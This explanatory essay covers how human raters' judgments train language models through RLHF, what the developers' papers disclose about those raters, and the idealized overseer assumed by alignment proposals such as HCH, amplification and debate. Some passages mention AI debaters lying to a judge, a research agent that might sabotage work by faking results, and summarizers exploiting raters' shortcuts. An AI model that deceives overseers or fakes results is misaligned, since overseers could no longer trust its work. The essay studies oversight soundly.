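# The overseer assumed in AI alignment proposals and the raters who train frontier models

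## How does human judgment enter the training of a language model?

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing until it predicts the next word well, which makes it fluent but not very useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3, a model at this stage. When prompted for a short story in French about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. The training that follows, called post-training, shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of it relies on human judgment, which people provide by reading what the model wrote and recording what they think of it.

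Raters are people paid to compare, score, correct or write answers for a language model. Research papers also call them annotators or labelers. They usually work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters and sells their work to developers. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, write instead of an overseer, meaning the person or process whose judgment a proposal uses to train or check an AI system. They can assume the overseer has as much time and wisdom as their argument requires, but in an actual training run, a rater often does the judging.

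Raters' judgments reach the model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant method of its kind. The steps Coyne describes are the same as those in the 2022 OpenAI paper, and few developers have since described their own so fully. Lambert writes in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that collecting preference data is among the most opaque parts of the process, and that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

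### From one choice to a trained model

Human judgment enters when a rater compares two answers a model has written to the same prompt. OpenAI took most of its prompts from what customers had typed into a test page for its models, so the rater had rarely written the prompt and had to infer from the text alone what the customer wanted. The rater, who has read the developer's instructions, picks the better answer. In many interfaces, the rater also indicates how much better it is. An early interface at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert points out that the training used only which answer the rater preferred, so a slight preference had the same effect on training as a strong one.

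A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater judged better. The preferred answer is not necessarily good. If both answers are wrong, the label records only which one the rater judged less wrong.

To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI showed each rater between four and nine answers and asked for a ranking. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The team collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts from some 40 contractors. To save money, it had only one person judge most comparisons.

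No developer can afford to ask a rater about every answer a model produces in training. So the developer builds a substitute, the reward model: a second language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

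P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 in favor of A gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of answers their raters had written.

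Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31, and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the rater picked B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores back together about 2.7 times as hard. A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction therefore changes the model more than a label that confirms it, whether the rater saw something the others had missed or clicked the wrong button.

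Suppose that many raters see the same pair and 73% of them choose A. The best-fitting gap is 1, but it would be the same whether everyone who paid attention preferred A and the rest answered carelessly, or a quarter of the raters sincerely preferred B after thinking it over. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard mathematics assumes one human with consistent wishes and treats departures from them as random noise, an assumption that fails in several ways. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, lists some of them. People's preferences shift while they are labeling and depend on how the question is framed. Preferences can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A person who finds one answer kinder and another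 more accurate has to combine both opinions into a single choice.

Once the reward model is ready, the language model goes back into training. It writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), trained summarizers on 60,000 human comparisons but had the reward model score two million answers, about 33 for each comparison.

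A model that chases a score this hard will sooner or later find answers that the reward model overrates. The usual defense is a leash. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model on the reward minus a penalty:

R = r - β · log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is twenty times as likely as it was under the original model receives a penalty of about 3β. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't correct errors in the labels.

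Developers also repeat this process, because a reward model fitted to the language model's earlier answers may misjudge its current ones. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth around half a million dollars, under which a vendor delivers new comparisons every week for six weeks. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne argues that almost everything he says about raters also applies to this method.

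The method can work well. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion. To these raters, a fairly small amount of human judgment improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, so it matters where that judgment comes from.

Human input includes more than preference labels. Raters write example answers for the model to imitate, and OpenAI trained on about 13,000 prompts with such answers before it used any comparisons. Raters also correct flawed answers, which shows the model what it should have written, and they attach safety labels to answers that, for instance, give harmful advice or denigrate a protected group. In adversarial testing, they try to provoke the model into misbehaving. Professionals write rubrics, which are lists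 of criteria with points, and a language model acting as an AI judge can use these to score any number of answers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' published terms, reproduces a clause from the system card (safety and testing report) for Claude Opus 4.8, according to which Anthropic buys preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing through outside platforms.

The scale of human feedback has grown a good deal since OpenAI's 40 contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms, with around 133 million exchanges, between May 2025 and April 2026. The second figure is not a count of judgments, because it covers exchanges with a model rather than labels, and some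 came from Anthropic's own staff. It does show that human feedback remained in use well after 2022. Lambert says it is unknown how the latest models' preference data divides between people and AI judges.

### Nothing above the label

The training pipeline treats raters' preference labels as the correct answers, and there is no better source to check them against. By contrast, the output of a program that looks for fractures in X-rays can eventually be checked against a better scan. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the questions they put to raters had no unambiguous ground truth, meaning no set of correct answers to mark the raters' choices against.

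Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the labels, fitting the model to the rest, and counting how often it predicts the held-out choices. Ouyang and colleagues ran a stricter version. They split their raters into five groups, fitted reward models to four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop means that the models had not merely memorized the quirks of particular people. But the left-out raters had passed the same screening and read the same instructions as the others. If raters in all five groups mistook a confident tone for accuracy, the held-out labels would contain that mistake too, and a reward model would score higher for reproducing it.

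Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have one vendor's raters judge a model that the same vendor's raters had trained. Their summarizers, for example, mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the raters preferred these summaries even to references written by people. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are easy to verify, and the researchers suspected that some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The model did very well by the raters' judgments, so someone outside the rating process had to read the summaries and question whether anybody had wanted this behavior.

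Developers have no ground truth to check labels against, so they look at inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters give the same judgment on the same item. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters and researchers chose the same summary about 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another no more often. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%. These researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with raters from their vendor, Scale AI, only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the researchers' 60% becomes 0.47, the 73% from the summary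 study becomes 0.46, and the two figures for Scale's raters become 0.17 and 0.28. Agreement rates don't prove labels right or wrong, because raters can share an error and can disagree over questions of taste.

Developers have some outside checks on raters' labels. They compare the labels with their own or insert golden questions, which are tasks whose answers they already know. In both cases the standard is usually another person's judgment, made earlier or by someone with more authority. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer and produce the label without a rater. Public tests of factual accuracy also help. Fewer of these checks are available for open-ended tasks. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in OpenAI's dataset, while classification and question answering, which automatic scoring handles well, made up about 18%.

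Individual bad labels may not matter much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and that dropping the choices raters had marked as uncertain made it worse. With enough labels, mistakes tend to cancel out unless many raters err in the same direction. Shared instructions and working conditions are an obvious source of such errors.

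When a frontier model learns to favor one answer over another, it learns this from someone's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues asked whom they were aligning their model to, and named a particular set of raters, whose preferences depended on their instructions, on being paid, and on who was instructing them. They also included the customers whose prompts determined what the raters saw, and themselves, because they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne would want to know what the raters are there for. The developer may overrule them whenever it disagrees if they merely stand in for its staff, but not if they speak for the public.

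## What kind of overseer do alignment proposals assume?

Much alignment research starts from the worry that AI systems will do work that no rater can assess just by reading it. A rater can tell whether a summary is clear, but may not know whether a plan for a city's transit system is good. Most proposals for dealing with this problem keep a human judge and look for ways to help that person, and they describe the judge as well as the help.

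Alignment proposals assume an idealized overseer with plenty of time to think, motivation to judge well, understanding of the question, and freedom to judge independently. All four depend heavily on employment, because an employer can grant or withhold them through deadlines, pay, assignments and rules.

### An overseer who thinks it over

Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked on human feedback at OpenAI, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this person the overseer and named him Hugh. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because the agent uses the ratings he does give as examples to predict the rest.

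In one version of Christiano's proposal, the agent predicts what Hugh, the overseer, would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. A few hours at a desk on a normal day seemed safer to Christiano than a much longer period, because a person who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities or convinced that they are living in a simulation.

Hugh also has to know what the agent is unsure about. Suppose the agent puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If Hugh instead rates waiting 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, because a delay does little harm, the expected rating for driving is still 0.99 but the one for waiting rises to about 0.995, so the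 agent waits. A single preference label can't express this difference because it records only which action is better.

Christiano considered an apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially. He expected the resulting agent to be half-hearted rather than hostile, and he expected people to notice the problem quickly unless the overseer approved of actions that concealed it. That is reassuring only if someone is in a position to notice. OpenAI's early summarizers copied whole sentences because raters rewarded it, and those raters judged the results to be very good.

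Christiano described a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", for questions too big for one person to answer in an afternoon. A person named Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. A question that would take Hugh years can be split among thousands of copies, each of whom works only briefly. Christiano called this the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but said it had plenty of problems.

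HCH relies on human judgment at every point, because some copy of Hugh always decides what to ask and what to make of the answers. Adding copies provides more time and perhaps more understanding, but not a better motive, because if Hugh is keen to finish early, so are all his copies. Christiano hoped the system would reflect enlightened judgment, at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise, but he also saw that the system can do less when the human is more guarded. Hugh need not represent a single person, since Christiano has also described the overseer as a process that involves contractors.

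### Breaking the question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method that aims at something like an endless chain of people who each consult the next, which nobody can build. A human expert receives a question and asks the current AI system smaller questions that would help to answer it. The expert then combines the system's answers into a final answer. A second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that the process can run many times without the expert. The AI system then trains on the final answers until it can give them in one step.

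At first the system's answers are useless, so the expert works alone. Once the system has learned to answer simple questions, the expert can use it on slightly harder ones, and the system then learns those too. If all goes well, it eventually approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of the expert.

The paper's main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The expert might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Each question splits further, with cost dividing into construction, maintenance and disruption to the landscape. Someone then has to combine the answers, deciding how to weigh the benefits and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues point out that there is no outside measure of a good answer here. The objective exists only in how the human combines the parts, and they want the AI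 system to learn those value judgments along with the skill. If the person acting as the expert followed an employer's rule for weighing cost against access, the system would learn that rule.

In amplification, the expert needs less knowledge than one might expect and never has to see a hundred-page design document whole. The copies also don't need to work together efficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the system can still learn from them. The paper also lists reasons why coordinating copies of an AI system should be easier than coordinating people, including that no one has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This advantage applies to the copies but not to the expert, who is still a person with a job.

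Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A fixed program stood in for the human expert. It had to break down between 6,000 and 24,000 questions per puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The method can therefore reduce the amount of human judgment needed, perhaps a thousandfold, but each human decision would then shape more of what the system learns. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can break down real problems.

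*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) stays closer to ordinary RLHF, in that human judgment enters through a user's feedback. The agent learns a reward function from its interaction with the user and then trains to score well on it. In the recursive version, agents that have already learned easier tasks help the user evaluate a harder one.

The overseer here is the person the agent is meant to serve. Leike and colleagues define the alignment problem as getting agents to act on the user's intentions, and they note that users often understand only implicitly what they want. Users have a reason to give careful feedback, since careless feedback leaves them with a worse assistant. OpenAI's raters did not have this reason, because they judged answers to other people's prompts.

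### Judging a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes setting two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game that each system is trained to win. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system won, following written instructions, for example that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing".

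Suppose two debaters are arguing before a judge about where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument stopped, without having to think of passports or compare every destination. This depends on the proposal's central claim, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

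"AI Safety via Debate" supports the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can check only short, simple arguments could, given perfect debaters, settle questions far too large to check alone, much as a beginner can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score. In the paper's experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The classifier had no deadline and no prior opinions about the digit, so the result does not show how well a person would judge.

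Irving and colleagues say that whether people can judge debates well enough is an empirical question. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Two of the psychological studies they cite found that time pressure affects this bias, and a third did not. They suggest remedies including majority votes, more weight for people who judge better, different instructions, and training. Developers may not be able to afford a human judge for every debate, so a model that predicts the human verdict would decide most of them.

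Irving and colleagues give the most attention to what the judge can understand. In one example, the debaters disagree about a proof of thousands of pages in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, and the judge can see that its conclusion follows from its premises even without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and they do not claim it will work. A debate might also run to a hundred statements while the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. They accept debates that end in an honest admission that the question is too hard, but write that successful lies "could be disastrous".

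The judge in a debate has to follow instructions as well as his or her own opinion. The instructions must require the judge to credit a debater who admits ignorance and justifies it, to punish misleading statements, and to accept that refuting one of an opponent's points can be enough to win. A judge may resist that last rule when another of the opponent's points was moving. These rules govern how the judge treats arguments, but the judge still decides which debater is right. An overseer can therefore work under detailed rules and still exercise independent judgment, provided the rules don't determine the verdict.

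### Are people good enough?

A year later, OpenAI researchers Irving and Askell (2019) focused on the judge instead of the debaters. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they argued that alignment research had neglected its human side. They define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with differences between groups taken into account. On this definition, a person's answer to a question is only evidence of those values.

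Irving and Askell list four reasons why the two can come apart:

- People have cognitive and ethical biases, and a direct question tends to get a fast, intuitive answer where a slower one would be better.
- They may lack the knowledge a question requires. To say whether an injury was malpractice, a person needs both medicine and law.
- Some questions take more thinking than a person can do, especially in a short time.
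- The right answer may be local. How much money a player should return in a game of trust depends on the community, and asking people what players should return can give a different answer from asking what most players do return.

Irving and Askell define the aligned answer as the one a person would give if someone helpfully pointed out their biases and they had all the knowledge in the world and as long as necessary to think. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. This overseer is entirely idealized, and Irving and Askell don't fully trust the definition. They cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature trapped inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, removing the errors may not leave a definite answer. They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing however long they reflect, and suggest that an AI system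 should then delay or choose something reasonable on either view.

Debate is supposed to approximate this state with real people, and whether it can depends on the judge. Irving and Askell think debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. An honest debater would correct a biased judge who is willing to adjust, but a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed would train debaters to confirm it. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and makes things worse below it, though they call this only an intuition. Nobody knew whether most people were above the threshold.

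Irving and Askell proposed testing this by experiment, with people in all the roles so they wouldn't have to wait for better AI. Two people debate a question whose answer the experimenters know, one of them lies, and a third person judges. The lie has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. In an early version, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only a single pixel from each debater. Honest debaters usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result because human liars are easy to trip up. For example, a judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as they could in 15 seconds.

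Trials with experts were more instructive. In one, two debaters argued about a problem in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next trial, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions. That judge chose correctly, as did several others who later read the transcript. Two informal trials among colleagues prove little, but they show how an able and willing judge can fail without a chance to ask what the question means. Even in these trials, the instructions limited judges to 15 to 20 minutes.

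Irving and Askell modeled the research program on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that brief training helps for a year or more. They hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. They set out seven questions for social scientists: how well people judge by default, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether the ability carries over from one subject to another, whether training can improve it, which kinds of question people answer best, which restrictions on debate make it easier to judge, and how judges should work together. None of the seven covers how to pay the judges or what would motivate them to judge well.

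That omission matters more at the scale Irving and Askell estimated. They thought the work might take as many as tens of thousands of people, who would answer questions and judge debates in tens of millions of short sessions, or about a thousand sessions each. Managers would have to recruit these people, train them, review their work and promote the best of them, all of which Irving and Askell mention. They expected those managers to select for judgment.

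### The human as an oracle

Six years later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, returned to the proposal. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. The agent might sabotage the work by faking results, and training by debate is meant to keep it honest.

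One of the sketch's key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. The assumption matters because the debate stands in for a much larger one, in which the debaters spell out every possible argument and counterargument and a human rules at the end of every branch. Running that full debate would be impractical, so the actual debate follows one branch and should reach the same result. If the human rulings are wrong, the actual debate will reach the wrong result even if it matches the full one perfectly. A model would replace most of the human judges, so Buhl and colleagues need the human judgments to be close enough to the truth and the model's judgments to be close enough to the humans'.

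Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, and worry only about systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim appeals to people's emotions. A deadline that leads every judge to skip the same check would also produce systematic errors. They would look for such errors in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where someone can verify the answer. They concede that the findings might not apply to other subjects, that there may be biases nobody knows to look for, and that it is unclear how much error is acceptable. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

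The 2025 sketch also makes the overseer's job easier by leaving out questions that involve value judgments. Irving, who co-wrote it, had made people's values the target of alignment in 2019 with Askell. The 2025 argument doesn't cover the work of a rater who has to choose between two pieces of personal advice.

Irving has since looked for a version of debate that could tolerate some systematic error. He treats the human as an oracle, a computer science term for something that answers questions by unspecified means. The oracle may answer the same question differently at different times. It is wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, and nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. A new rule lets Bob replace the human's answers on up to 1% of questions with any answers he likes. Alice can then win only with an argument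 that would survive no matter which questions the human gets wrong.

The 1% figure is hard to define because it depends on which questions are counted. People may err on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters may steer toward strange questions that all fall within that 1%. Letting Bob overrule 1% of all human answers may also be too generous. The answers that bear on any one dispute are a tiny part of that total, so he might be able to overrule every one that Alice needs. The figure is also hard to check, because many of the questions have no known answer. One option is to give a sample of them to larger and more expert teams with more time, and see how often the answers change. Unlike an oracle, a real judge has a deadline, a wage and an employer, and any effect these have on the judge's answers has to fit within the 1%.

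In the table, "stated" marks a property that a proposal spells out, and "implied" marks one that it needs but leaves unspoken.

| Proposal | Time to think | Motive to judge well | Understanding of the question | Freedom to judge for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents | Stated: a few hours | Implied | Stated: knows the situation | Implied |
| HCH | Implied: many copies share the work | Partly stated: "prudent and wise" | Implied: copies can be consulted | Implied |
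| Iterated amplification | Implied | Implied | Stated: can split the question and combine the answers | Implied: the expert's choices set the objective |
| Recursive reward modeling | Implied | Implied: the user's own aims are at stake | Implied: AI assistants help | Implied |
| Debate | Implied: time pressure is a worry | Implied | Stated: can settle the final point | Stated: decides the winner under written instructions |
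| 2025 safety case | Implied | Implied | Stated: reliably rewards correct answers | Implied: value questions are excluded |

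## What have developers disclosed about their raters?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published papers that described their raters in some detail, mostly in the appendices. The researchers explained where they found the raters, how they tested them and how often the raters agreed with them. These raters had more training and time than a skeptic might guess, but less than most alignment proposals assume.

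### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI at first left most of this work to a vendor. For the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues wrote a description of each task, and Scale AI taught it to a small group of trusted raters. Those raters labeled a large set of examples, and Scale used the examples on which several of them agreed as benchmarks. The project used quality-control questions to identify bad workers and threw away their labels. A system like this catches inattentive raters, but not a misunderstanding that the trusted raters share.

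*Learning to summarize from human feedback* attributes the earlier project's trouble to a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and the quality the raters were judging. This time the researchers managed the raters directly. They compared many summaries, hired a few raters to do the same, and talked through the disagreements. Then they wrote instructions for a larger group, recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and it fired the weakest as the project went on. It paid by the hour rather than by the comparison.

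Parts of the procedure deliberately slowed raters down. Before seeing the original post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. No rule set how much clarity to give up for accuracy, so raters had to learn this through practice and from the researchers, who gave feedback, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and occasionally made video calls.

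On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margins of error. On the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, agreement among the researchers fell to about 65%. When the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, agreement rose to about 95%, but raters usually judged alone. Discussion may have drawn attention to something one researcher had overlooked, or the more insistent researcher may have won.

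OpenAI could also improve the labels more cheaply by having three raters judge the same pair and taking their most common choice, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The company still collected only one label for most comparisons because it wanted as many comparisons as possible.

Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants before hiring them as raters for InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models from 2022. Applicants flagged text that might upset people, ranked answers from best to worst, and wrote their own replies to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both the flagging and the ranking. They graded the written replies on a seven-point scale and looked for an average of 6. These were soft cutoffs, and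 the researchers said the final choice was subjective.

A cutoff like this selects people who judge as the researchers do. Coyne takes it as a sign that the raters' job was to extend the researchers' judgments to new cases. The cutoff is a reasonable way to hire for that job, but an applicant who noticed something the researchers had missed would have scored lower for it.

The test may not have selected more consistent raters either. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, to see whether people who had supplied no training data would also like the models' answers. These untested raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group. The test was also meant to find people who notice harmful text, which agreement rates don't measure.

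OpenAI changed its written instructions to raters during the project. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore label the same pair of answers differently at the two stages without changing their mind. In borderline cases during the evaluation, raters had to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. They generally had to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, though some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

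Nineteen of the 40 or so raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. All 19 found the instructions clear and nine in ten thought the pay was fair, though the raters who didn't answer may have been less satisfied.

### Choosing raters who write well

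*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant that learned from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Anthropic did not select these raters for agreement. They held open-ended conversations with the model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The raters wrote the requests themselves, unlike in most of OpenAI's comparisons, so they knew what they had meant to ask. This makes them more like the user Leike and colleagues imagined, although people paid to make up requests may not care much about the answers.

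Anthropic began with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. The researchers evaluated only the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had supplied about 80% of the data. They read these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, then chose which workers to keep. They guessed that people who wrote well and started interesting discussions would also judge replies better. This guess was also convenient, because a researcher can form an opinion of someone's writing from a quick read, whereas checking labels means redoing the comparisons.

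Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a varied dataset and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller dataset they had checked more closely. They found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the final dataset.

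When Anthropic's researchers later compared labels, they agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor compared with OpenAI's. After the same correction for guessing as before, 63% becomes 0.26, while the 77% from the summary project becomes 0.54. It is hard to know how much of this gap is due to the raters. Anthropic had not trained them to judge as its researchers did, so some disagreement was to be expected, and choosing between two turns of a free conversation is a different task from choosing between two summaries. Anthropic's reward models also predicted raters' choices better as the number of labels grew, which would not happen if the labels were random.

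Another result is harder to explain by differences of opinion. Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest, yet the raters often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, but noted that a dead link is probably one of the easiest lies to expose.

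### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind tried to narrow each judgment its raters made. Its chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), had to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. The researchers kept the rules short so that raters could understand each one without reading the others. They consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. Raters could therefore apply those rules without working out the limits of such advice themselves.

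Raters also chose the best of several replies. When Sparrow had searched the web, they saw a short passage from the page it had used and recorded whether the passage supported the reply. This saved them from doing their own research, but what the passage left out could mislead them. In one published example, Sparrow answered that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* was the most performed Shakespeare play, with 118 stagings. The passage gave the same number, so a careful rater who saw only the passage could easily have accepted the answer. But the full page showed that the count came from a sample of 1,000 productions, so 118 was not the total.

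DeepMind gave its raters an interactive tutorial and checked their comprehension. It still found that raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule and often lacked the knowledge or context to judge whether the evidence supported a reply. Some of the requirements were ambiguous. An independent ethics committee reviewed the study, including the raters' pay. Raters could, without penalty, skip any task or rule that distressed them.

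### Ten minutes per comparison

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the raters for an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions and cited its sources. Raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two of the model's answers, and about 15 minutes to produce an example for it to imitate. They generally had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a video and a detailed instruction document, and went through a paid trial of a few hours in which the researchers checked their work by hand. OpenAI paid them by the hour.

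In the full procedure, a rater read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked how well those sources supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant. The rater then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several points, and gave a verdict on which was more useful overall. Training used only this verdict. For most of the project, OpenAI required the full procedure on only one comparison in ten and let raters go straight to the verdict on the rest.

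Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a claim was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable source. Someone without special training can often answer that question in ten minutes. The researchers did not ask raters to find out whether an answer was true, because they thought independent research would be difficult and subjective. The overseer can then understand the question, as the proposals require, but because the researchers chose an easier one. If a reputable source is wrong, the rater may reward the error.

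WebGPT had 56 raters, 10 from Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI, and the five busiest supplied about half the data. OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 examples, which would have taken roughly 5,100 hours at the average time for each type. If the top five also worked half the hours, each spent more than 500 hours, or about three months full-time. They must have come to know the task very well, and any blind spots they shared would have strongly influenced WebGPT.

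The table lists the WebGPT figures with those from the other projects that reported how often two people agreed when judging pairs of answers. The tasks differed, so a higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean better raters.

| Project | Raters came from | Basis for hiring or keeping them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Speed and agreement with researchers | With researchers: 77% on one set, about 73% across the training data. Among raters: 72% |
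| Nakano and colleagues | Upwork, Surge AI | Paid trial, checked by hand | With researchers: 74%. Among raters: 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Upwork, Scale | Screening test with soft cutoffs, including 75% agreement with researchers | Among tested raters: 72.6%. Among untested raters: 77.3% |
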